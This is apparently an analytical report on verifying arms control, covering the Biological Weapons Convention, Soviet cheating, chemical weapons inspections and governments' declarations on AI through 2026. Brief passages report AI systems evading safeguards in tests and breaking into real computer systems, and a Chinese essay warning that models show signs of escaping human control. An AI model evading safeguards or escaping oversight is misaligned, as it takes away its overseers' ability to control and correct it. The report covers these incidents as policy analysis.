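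The United States lost little by giving up the weapons. Germs act slowly, and wind and sunlight make their effects hard to predict, so few military plans depended on them. Nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, and Nixon told the speechwriter William Safire that the United States would respond with them against anyone who used germs. Biological weapons are also far cheaper than nuclear ones. If American research showed poorer countries how to make them, the United States would lose some of its military advantage.

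Nixon also had political reasons. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah after a trial of nerve gas, and critics at home and abroad were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Nixon could answer some of this criticism by renouncing biological weapons, and still keep the tear gas and herbicides.

Unlike Kennedy's 1963 pledge on atmospheric nuclear tests, Nixon's 1969 pledge to give up biological weapons was hard for Soviet officials to check. They could read that the Americans were closing a germ weapons plant in Arkansas, but they could not rule out a secret one elsewhere.

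Many Soviet officials apparently assumed that the United States still had a secret biological weapons programme. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of the Soviet programme who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that Soviet weapons scientists did not believe Nixon and thought the Americans had just hidden their work better. Alibek joined the programme only in the mid-1970s, so his account is better evidence of what its staff later believed than of how the Politburo reacted to Nixon's announcement. The diplomat and historian Raymond Garthoff has argued that American intelligence fed the suspicion by using double agents to pass Moscow false reports of a continuing programme. If he is right, American intelligence was undermining Nixon's sincere declaration that the programme had ended.

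Suspicion may not have been the main motive, though. Leading Soviet biologists were telling the government that genetics would make much better weapons possible, and they wanted money for their field, which the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had wrecked with Stalin's support. They would probably have asked for a weapons programme even if they had believed Nixon.

Soviet diplomats were meanwhile moving towards a treaty. Britain had proposed a separate ban on biological weapons, but the Soviet Union wanted one treaty to cover chemical weapons as well. The Soviet Union dropped this demand in March 1971, and the two superpowers submitted identical drafts that August. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in 1975.

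### What the convention requires

Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful or protective justification, or weapons designed to deliver them. The ban depends on purpose, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. This wording has lasted well because it covers organisms that nobody could have made in 1972. But it also means that finding a tank of anthrax does not prove a violation without evidence of what it is for.

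Members must also destroy any stocks, refrain from helping others get such weapons, and pass laws to enforce the ban at home. Article X gives them a right to share in the peaceful uses of biology, which became important in later negotiations. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of germs in war.

The convention set up no inspectorate or any other organisation. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation. No member made a formal complaint until 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of military work in Ukrainian laboratories. Only China voted with Russia for an inquiry.

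American officials accepted a ban without checks because they doubted that inspections could work and did not think cheating would matter much. They judged the gain from having the weapon, W − V in Coe and Vaynman's terms, to be small, while Soviet leaders apparently thought it was large.

### A secret programme behind a drug company

The Soviet Union, one of three governments that took charge of the treaty's official documents, was starting the largest biological weapons programme in history at about the time the treaty opened for signature. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation set up in the early 1970s that presented itself as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. According to Alibek, the whole programme employed some 60,000 people at its height in the 1980s. In wartime, one factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in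 a little over seven months, though actual stocks were smaller.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government voiced its suspicions in 1980, but the Soviet explanation was possible, since anthrax was common in the region's livestock and people can catch it from meat. Outside experts disagreed about the cause for more than a decade. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged the Nixon administration to give up germ weapons, found the Soviet account plausible.

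The dispute ended only when investigators could work in the city. Meselson and colleagues interviewed the victims' families and plotted where each victim had been on Monday 2 April. Most had been in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, in the direction the wind blew that day, and animals had died in villages farther along the same line. Contaminated meat would not have produced that pattern. The team published its results in 1994. By then Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, had publicly blamed the military.

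Western governments learned about the rest of the programme largely from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a far bigger effort than Western intelligence had suspected. Britain and the United States confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Soviet sites. The hosts had cleaned up beforehand, but a technician at a Siberian virus institute told a British visitor that the staff worked with smallpox. The institute's managers then denied it.

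Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in 1992 and agreed to mutual visits with Britain and the United States. The visits lapsed within a few years, and the Western teams never got into Russia's main military laboratories. The US government still says Russia has an offensive programme, and Russia denies it.

### Annual declarations

In 1986, seven years after the Sverdlovsk outbreak, the treaty's members agreed to exchange information every year. They were to report on high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and from 1991 also on biodefence programmes, vaccine factories and past weapons work. These confidence-building measures came fourteen years after the treaty opened for signature, whereas the path set out at the start of this report places such measures before a treaty.

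A government that files no declaration faces no penalty. Until about 2020, fewer than half of the members filed one in a typical year, and only a little over half have done so since. Nobody checks the declarations either. The Soviet Union filed them in the late 1980s while its agency Biopreparat was developing biological weapons. Russia's declaration for 1992 admitted in vague terms to a past offensive programme, after President Yeltsin had already acknowledged it.

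### The collapse of the inspection protocol

The revelations about the Soviet programme persuaded many governments that the treaty needed inspections. Talks on a legally binding protocol began in Geneva in 1995. By the spring of 2001 their Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required members to declare their biodefence laboratories and certain other facilities, and created an organisation to visit some of these sites and investigate accusations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the text and said that no amendment could make it acceptable.

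The American delegation argued that the protocol would not catch a country determined to cheat and would expose honest members to spying. Drug companies feared losing trade secrets. A firm's most valuable property may be a strain of microbe and the method for growing it, and an inspector could take both with a small sample and a page of notes. Russian experts had visited Pfizer plants in 1994 under the agreement on mutual visits, and the visits reportedly hardened the industry's opposition.

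Biodefence caused similar trouble. A laboratory that tests vaccines against anthrax has to keep anthrax, and its records show which attacks the country could not withstand. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that a Pentagon agency had secretly built a small germ factory in Nevada with equipment from ordinary suppliers, to find out whether a terrorist could do so unnoticed. The factory made only harmless bacteria, but the United States had left the project out of its annual declarations, and inspectors who came across the plant would have had difficulty telling it from a weapons plant.

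The third dispute was about trade. The United States and its allies coordinate their export controls on dangerous microbes and equipment through the Australia Group. Iran and several other developing countries said these controls violated Article X and wanted the protocol to loosen them. The United States refused. Some of these countries also disliked intrusive visits, so the protocol might well have failed even if the United States had supported it.

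### Talks on compliance since 2022

Members did not return to verification for two decades. CBW Events, which reports on the convention's meetings, traces the revival to an American proposal in 2021 for an expert working group. A review conference set up such a group by consensus in December 2022 and gave it seven topics, including compliance and verification. Guthrie reported for the same publication that the group failed to adopt a final report in December 2025 and had to continue into 2026.

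The draft report would create two new bodies, one to review advances in science and one to promote cooperation, and a further working group to discuss compliance and verification. It would not create inspections. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes how even the proposal for a further working group caused disputes in August. The United States questioned language about "legally-binding" measures, and India wanted any future arrangement to apply equally to every member. CBW Events also records an earlier argument over whether the new group should address only what the treaty forbids, which would exclude export controls and technology sharing.

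By the end of the August session the delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text. That figure overstates their progress, because the group works by consensus and delegates accepted each paragraph on the understanding that it would lapse if they could not agree on the whole. They had also set aside some of the hardest questions, including sanctions and whether the new bodies should need consensus to act. Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the draft in several sessions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out transfer controls, which had also divided negotiators in 2001, as still deeply contested.

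Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding", according to a United Nations transcript. The last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. Secretary-General António Guterres told the delegates in a message that AI was making biological weapons easier to develop and that the treaty still provided no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). If the delegates agree, the 2027 review conference can set up a group to discuss verification, more than fifty years after the ban took effect.

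### A fermenter, a missile silo and a data centre

Vaynman and Volpe look to two properties of a technology to explain why inspections worked for missiles but not for biological weapons. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It is high when the military and civilian versions look different, come from different production lines and sit in different places, and when converting one into the other takes a long time. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many uses are highly integrated.

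Each property affects a different side of the trade-off between proving compliance and protecting secrets. When military and civilian uses look alike, a rival needs closer access to detect cheating. When the technology is widely used, the same access exposes more that is unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe expect arms control to fail when a technology's uses are hard to tell apart and it is also highly integrated, a combination they call a dead zone. Either problem alone is manageable. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little there about the country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but mentioned no danger to the rest of their defences.

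A missile silo is one of the easiest cases for arms control, because it has no civilian use and few other activities depend on it. Long-range rockets were once harder to classify. In 1962 American intelligence found that the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. When the United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, it therefore wanted to inspect space-launch centres as well, and the Soviet Union refused. By 1971 American analysts could tell the two kinds of rocket apart, because the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in silos, while its space rockets had become larger and stood on well-known open pads. Satellites had also improved, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that the change in the rockets mattered in its own right, and it helps explain why SALT I could work without inspectors.

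A fermenter, the steel tank in which companies grow microbes, is close to the opposite. As Daley points out, it can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the building around it may be full of valuable processes unrelated to weapons. The owner can quickly switch products and clean the tank afterwards. Daley adds that this doesn't fully explain the failure of 2001, since ordinary politics also contributed a good deal, but it made the political disputes harder to settle.

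| | Can an observer tell military from civilian use? | How integrated is the technology? | Agreement so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silo | Yes, from a satellite | Very little | Limits, first checked by satellite and later by inspectors |
| Fermenter | Rarely, even from inside the building | Widely in industry, little in armed forces | A ban without checks |
| AI data centre | The building is visible, but its purpose may not be | Widely in industry and increasingly in armed forces | None |

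Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. Any sign of military purpose is likely to be hidden in code, and states will not want to show each other code used throughout their economies and armed forces. They suggest that governments limit what states do with AI rather than what AI they possess, because the effects of its use are visible. Under such limits, however, nobody can respond to a violation until the damage is done.

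Daley places large computing clusters somewhere between missile silos and fermenters in how hard they are to inspect, because clusters are hard to hide but can do civilian and secret work side by side.

I think the form of the rule matters here as much as the technology. The biological weapons ban depends on the purpose of the work, so an inspector would have to judge intentions. A compute threshold would apply to any training run above a certain size, whether a defence ministry or an advertising firm ordered it. Inspectors would have to measure the run but not judge its purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) outlines six possible methods for measuring it. A threshold would therefore remove much of the problem of distinguishability, though the problem of secrets would remain.

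### Chemical weapons: inspectors and an unused right

Chemical weapons are a hard test for the two-variable theory. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Members declare their weapons and the plants that handle listed chemicals. Inspectors watched the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, which ended in the United States in 2023. They also visit about 200 industrial plants in a normal year.

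Yet Vaynman and Volpe give chemical and modern biological weapons identical scores. Both are hard to distinguish from civilian technology, little integrated into armed forces and highly integrated into industry. They still place biological weapons in the dead zone and chemical weapons in the zone where inspections can work, arguing that chemical weapons had only a niche role in armed forces. The same was true of biological weapons, so distinguishability and integration, at least as scored, cannot explain why only the chemical treaty has inspectors.

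Quantity probably explains part of why chemical weapons are subject to treaty inspections and biological weapons are not. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent to fight a war, and making it takes particular ingredients that inspectors can list and count. Microbes multiply, so a state can destroy its stock and regrow it from a vial. The chemical industry also helped design the inspections and secured rules to protect its secrets, while much of the American drug industry fought the biological protocol.

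Besides routine visits, the chemical treaty lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory at short notice, and the host cannot refuse. The host may cover equipment and restrict access to protect secrets, and the OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote. No member has ever demanded a challenge inspection. A government that made an accusation and found nothing would be embarrassed, and its target might demand an inspection in return. The right may still deter some cheating, but after nearly thirty years without a challenge inspection, a cheat has little reason to expect one.

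Inspection has not prevented violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention either. Syria joined in 2013, gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and kept using chemical weapons. But in April 2020 OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Establishing responsibility took three years, compared with more than a decade after the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

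### Is an unverified ban worth having?

The case against the biological weapons treaty is strong. The Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing. South Africa, another member, ran a secret programme in the 1980s, and Iraq, which had signed but not yet ratified, filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin before the Gulf War of 1991. None of these programmes came to light through the treaty, and it may have helped the Soviet Union a little, since its main rival, the United States, had stopped competing.

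Defenders reply that the treaty established a norm against the weapons. CBW Events argues that biological weapons never spread as widely as many commentators had feared, and gives the treaty much of the credit. It is hard to know how much credit the treaty deserves. Nixon gave up the weapons before the treaty existed, largely because they were not very useful, and other governments may have avoided them for the same reason.

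The behaviour of states that cheated is better evidence. Soviet leaders spent heavily to disguise their programme as a drug company and hid it from most of their own diplomats. A state cannot openly threaten to use a weapon it denies having, so secrecy removed much of the weapon's value as a deterrent. When Britain and the United States confronted Gorbachev, they could accuse the Soviet Union of violating the treaty, and neither Gorbachev nor Yeltsin claimed a right to the weapons. No government claims that right today, whereas several say openly that they need nuclear weapons.

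The norm therefore made biological weapons more awkward to own without stopping governments that badly wanted them. The United States could accept this because it still had nuclear weapons and thought a state that cheated would gain little. An unverified ban on dangerous AI would be much riskier, because a state that secretly used AI to speed up its own research could benefit for years without threatening anybody or admitting that the system existed.

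## What governments have declared about dangerous AI, and how rivals read it

Nixon sincerely gave up biological weapons in 1969, but many Soviet officials apparently did not believe him. Governments that declare positions on AI face the same difficulty. A rival can read the statement but cannot see inside the laboratories and ministries behind it, and it knows that an insincere government might say the same thing. Political scientists have a theory about which statements a rival should believe, and it helps in judging what governments have said about AI since 2023.

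### What makes a statement credible

A signal is credible if a government that didn't mean it would be unwilling to send it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make a signal credible. They can tie their hands by committing themselves in public, so that audiences at home will punish them if they back down. Or they can sink costs by doing something expensive at once, such as mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this also raises the risk of war.

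Fearon conceded that the logic does not hold in every real case. Slantchev (2005) pointed out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilisation belongs to both categories, because it costs money whatever happens and improves a state's chances if war comes. Once a model includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible again.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies technology and security, applied the theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions*. It used a longer list of four signals, which differ in when a state bears a loss and whether it can avoid it.

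| Signal | When the state pays | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public policy statement or a vote in an international body |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | Building large facilities for testing AI |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continuing to account for the chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At once, but it can recover some of the cost by how it acts | Investing in AI models whose workings are easier to interpret |

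A statement that carries none of these costs is cheap talk. If an American official privately assured a Chinese counterpart that the United States would never use a far superior AI to threaten China's survival, Beijing would learn very little, because a government planning to do exactly that would give the same assurance as a sincere one to avoid being attacked first.

*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) used a model of crisis bargaining to show that even nonbinding statements can change how a rival sees a state's intentions. States that feel threatened build arms, find new allies or strike first, so a government has reason to be careful about sounding hostile. By that reasoning, rivals should give more weight to threats than to reassurances, since a government risks little by sounding friendly.

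Costly signals may also fail if a state expects AI to make it overwhelmingly powerful, as Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain. A few symbols make their argument easier to follow. Let v be what a state gains if its rival believes its promise of restraint and does not attack. Let g be the extra gain that an aggressive state expects from breaking the promise once it has the AI. A restrained state will pay a sunk cost s if

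s < v

and an aggressive state will pay it if

s < v + g

An aggressive state would make any sacrifice that a restrained one would, so the rival can't use sacrifices to tell them apart. Tying hands with a promise works only if the penalty for breaking it is greater than g, the gain from breaking it. That penalty is mostly lost reputation, and it may shrink as the state grows stronger, because other countries lose the means to punish it.

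A promise may also end when the leaders who made it leave office. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the US government about any training run above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. It had lasted less than fifteen months, so a Chinese analyst who took it as a sign of lasting American policy would have been wrong.

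Patell and Guest are less pessimistic about realistic cases. A rival will probably be unsure whether AI can give anyone such dominance, whether the United States is close to it, and whether Washington would abuse it. Given that much doubt, modest reassurance might be enough to prevent an attack.

### What the United States has said

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons dates from 2012. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, says the January 2023 update was the first major one. Under the directive, people must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and senior officials must review many new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them.

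The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, but Horowitz (2025) complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials and foreign leaders often cite such a requirement. A rival who trusted the Pentagon officials' summaries would have misunderstood American policy.

The directive also has a large gap, because it covers weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action for a commander (Rosen and Anderson-Samways, *AI Decision Support Systems*). It would probably not cover a targeting system like the one linked to the destruction of the Iranian school in February 2026.

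The Secretary of War has called for the armed forces to adopt AI at "wartime speed". *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that Congress should respond by writing a minimum of human involvement into law. A law would bind the government more firmly than the Pentagon's own directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite without anyone else's approval.

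President Trump's statements on the dangers of AI in general shifted a good deal within ten weeks. On 14 September 2026 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (September 2026). That month he also brought together a group of executives, who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (November 2026). On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he told other leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump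 warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026).

A foreign analyst comparing these statements would find that Trump's description of the danger had changed much more than US policy. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had told the UN Security Council on 23 September that fast progress in AI was no reason to pause, according to a Chinese report on the meeting, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026). Trump was still rejecting global rules two months later. His remarks do not commit the United States to any step that another country could check.

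The vocabulary may also mislead. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump spoke in Shenzhen of "SI", for superintelligence. Since September the US government has used that word both for AI in general and in the researchers' narrower sense. In the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting, Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but the word's two uses make it hard to tell how much cooperation he was offering.

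### What China has said

China's position has been steadier but no easier to check. In October 2023 President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an alternative to an American declaration of the same year. The initiative calls for human control of AI, testing according to the level of risk, prudence by major powers in military uses and a larger role for the United Nations. It also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI. The day before the announcement, the United States had tightened its export controls on advanced chips. The initiative was probably both a safety proposal and a complaint about the chip controls, and officials in Washington could read it as either.

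Chinese officials have warned about loss of control for some years. When the Security Council first debated AI, in 2023, China said the technology should not become a "runaway horse" (Zhang, 2026, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*). On 14 September 2026, the day of Trump's "hoax" remark, Chinese authorities published the third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, with a revised classification of risks and recommended countermeasures. In Shenzhen, Xi urged China and the United States to coordinate on keeping AI under human control.

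*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026), an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, gave the bluntest warning. It said that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (LessWrong, November 2026). The party uses Qiushi to explain its thinking to its own officials, so the essay is better evidence of Chinese concern than a speech written for foreigners, but it does not require any ministry or company to act.

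### What governments have declared together

Governments have also issued a series of joint texts. None of them is legally binding.

| Text | Who backed it | Who did not | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Russia | Almost nothing |
| US-led declaration on military AI, 2023 | More than 50 countries | China, Russia | Little, since most weapons tests and reviews are secret |
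| Texts of the REAIM summits on military AI, 2023, 2024 and 2026 | About 60 countries at each of the first two, 35 at the third | Russia; China in 2024 and 2026; the United States in 2026 | Almost nothing |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 21 countries and the European Commission by the following day | The United States, China | Nothing yet |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies | The United States, China, Google, Meta | Whether signatories publish test results |

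The Bletchley Declaration came out of a British summit on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Its signatories accepted that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people misused or lost control of them. They promised to study the risks together and develop policies at home, but set no deadlines or common standard. Getting China and the United States to sign the same description of the danger was still an achievement, and it proved hard to repeat. At a successor summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

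The American declaration on military AI has more practical content. Governments that endorse it commit to reviewing whether their systems comply with the laws of war, testing the systems, training the people who use them, and being able to switch off any system that behaves in unintended ways. The United States also weakened the declaration while gaining support for it. The first version, of February 2023, included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that other countries endorsed that November left this out.

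The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced increasingly specific texts but lost the support of the two strongest AI powers, the United States and China. Both countries backed the first call to action, in The Hague in February 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States supported a more detailed blueprint, which restored the language on human control of nuclear weapons, but China did not. In February 2026, 35 of about 85 governments at a summit in Spain endorsed a list of principles, but neither the United States nor China did.

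The declarations of autumn 2026 came after AI systems evaded safeguards during tests and broke into real computer systems. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president published on 21 September, leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also wanted UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and call states together when AI reached certain levels of ability. By the next day, 21 countries were behind the call, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The call is unusual in naming verification as an aim, but its signatories only agreed to "explore" the institution that might carry it out.

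Two days later, the Security Council heard from company leaders as well as governments. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and with ways for states to assess and verify what frontier AI can do. Shang and Tan report that Russia's delegate wanted each state to decide on its own controls and any international dialogue to remain between governments. France, which chaired the meeting, called for common rules under the United Nations.

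President Macron hosted the Paris Call on 9 November. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted only six countries and ten companies. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign.

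The companies promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to build ways to shut models down, even during training and internal use. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers. All signatories agreed to publish their evaluation findings, except sensitive ones, in a common format.

The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Companies will support independent evaluators "where appropriate" and in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could comply without changing anything. The signatories called for urgent results on verification but set up no body to carry it out. On incidents, they agreed to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help". The French safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacked teeth, and on these points the criticism seems fair.

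At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked UN members to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). A day later he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The Secretary-General can't oblige anyone to join a framework he proposes, and Trump had rejected global rules four days before the Barbados speech.

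### How a rival tests a declaration

Governments rarely take each other's declarations at face value. They compare them with other evidence, much of it public.

Military doctrine is the most direct source, though Horowitz's complaint about the Pentagon directive shows that even the Pentagon's own officials can misdescribe it. Budgets reveal priorities that officials may not admit in speeches. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. Two years earlier, Shoker and colleagues noted, a proposal before the Senate would have given $10 million to the American institute that tests AI models for safety, while Britain had given its counterpart £100 million. A rival could reasonably conclude that Washington cared more about using AI than about testing it. China does not publish comparable details of its military budget, so American researchers have studied its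 army's purchase notices instead.

Domestic law is good evidence because a government has to accept its drawbacks at home. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require security assessments for services that could influence public opinion. They exempt models that companies develop but do not offer to the public, so they contain little about dangerous models kept inside a laboratory. An American reader would learn that Beijing was willing to restrict its own companies and that its first concern was the content chatbots show to citizens.

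Chinese officials seldom argue about policy in public, so foreigners also read party newspapers and well-connected scholars. The May 2026 newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects examples from around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing that month. The official People's Daily called AI safety a challenge shared by the two countries. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and preferred narrow steps, such as exchanges on safety testing and ways to communicate about AI incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also favoured sharing incident reports, but warned that China would not accept rules "defined unilaterally by the US".

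These scholars do not speak for the government, but their views help shape the debate inside China and sometimes precede policy. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the two governments to revive their official talks on AI, and in May they agreed to do so.

Unofficial meetings let experts ask questions that diplomats avoid. The Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both Cold War blocs met from 1957, are a precedent. At Pugwash in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists discussed sealed automatic seismic stations that could record earthquakes and nuclear tests without resident inspectors. Three months later Khrushchev brought the idea into official bargaining in his December letter to Kennedy.

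There are similar meetings about AI. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. In March 2024, at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. By November 2026, Qiushi had published a closely related warning. This doesn't show that the meeting led to the warning, because AI systems had given everyone plenty of reason for alarm in the meantime.

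Rivals can also mistake a company's actions for its government's policy. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military scholars' reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The scholars repeatedly treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Someone who thinks this way might take OpenAI's signature on the Paris Call as a hint of American policy, or assume that Washington told Google not to sign. CSET warns more generally that companies lead in AI and that their interests may differ from those of their governments.

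### Do declarations build norms or replace action?

Shoker and colleagues, two of whom worked at OpenAI at the time, argue that voluntary measures are practical because governments that distrust each other can adopt them quickly, and the American government can do so without a vote in Congress. Stating a rule also gives other countries the language to accuse a violator. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it kept notifying the United States of missile launches under a Cold War arrangement, which somewhat reassured American officials when they feared nuclear escalation.

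Some ideas about AI have spread from one declaration to the next. The United States dropped the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons from its declaration in 2023, but the sentence returned in Seoul in 2024, and two months later Biden and Xi affirmed the principle together. The Bletchley summit also commissioned a scientific review of AI risks, now called the International AI Safety Report. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential think tank in Beijing, cited that report as evidence that AI abilities were advancing rapidly. An American negotiator who relies on the same report now has some common ground with Chinese counterparts.

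The opposing case is that declarations let governments look responsible while giving up little. In CSET's scheme, a public promise constrains a leader only if somebody will notice a breach and punish it. Voters are unlikely to notice that a defence ministry skipped a test of a secret system. Most of the declarations are also too vague to break, and the governments with the most to give up have increasingly declined to sign them. The US government endorsed a declaration on responsible military AI in 2023, and by 2026 it was pushing its armed forces to adopt AI at wartime speed. Part of the problem is that these two policies are compatible on paper.

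It is harder to show that declarations displace stronger measures. The evidence would have to be a binding agreement that governments were ready to make but dropped because a declaration had satisfied the public. No such agreement on frontier AI was close between 2023 and 2026. In the autumn of 2026, Washington objected to international rules as such, so it would probably have rejected a treaty even without the Paris Call.

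Declarations seem to do the most good when a rival can check them without the speaker's help, as with Kennedy's 1963 pledge on atmospheric nuclear tests. The nearest equivalent in AI so far is the promise in the Paris Call to publish test results in a common format. Outsiders will be able to see whether companies publish their results and compare them, but not what a company left out as sensitive or whether it has a stronger model it didn't report.

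## The United States and China, 2024 to 2026: from a nuclear statement to an incident channel

In two and a half years of on-and-off talks about AI, the United States and China have issued one matching statement on nuclear weapons and promised to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Most progress came at meetings between their presidents, and the two governments have often described the same outcome in different words.

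### Geneva and Lima, 2024

At a summit in California in November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that their officials should discuss AI. The officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and published no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

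The two governments had sent different kinds of officials. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a technology director from the National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for critical technologies led the American side. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, and the science ministry and internet regulator had only supporting roles. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the talks as part of a wider effort to steady the relationship, much like earlier climate talks. Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks.

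This mismatch probably helps explain why so little came of the meeting. Diplomats responsible for the whole relationship naturally brought up one of its largest grievances, the chip controls, and the Biden administration had said beforehand that it would not negotiate over them. No second round followed. After Trump returned to office in January 2025, the channel lapsed and the State Department envoy's post ended too.

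The main result of 2024 was a statement by Biden and Xi in Lima on 16 November, which affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the sentence in nearly identical words. It marked a change in declaratory policy for China. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment, and in May an American arms control official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it.

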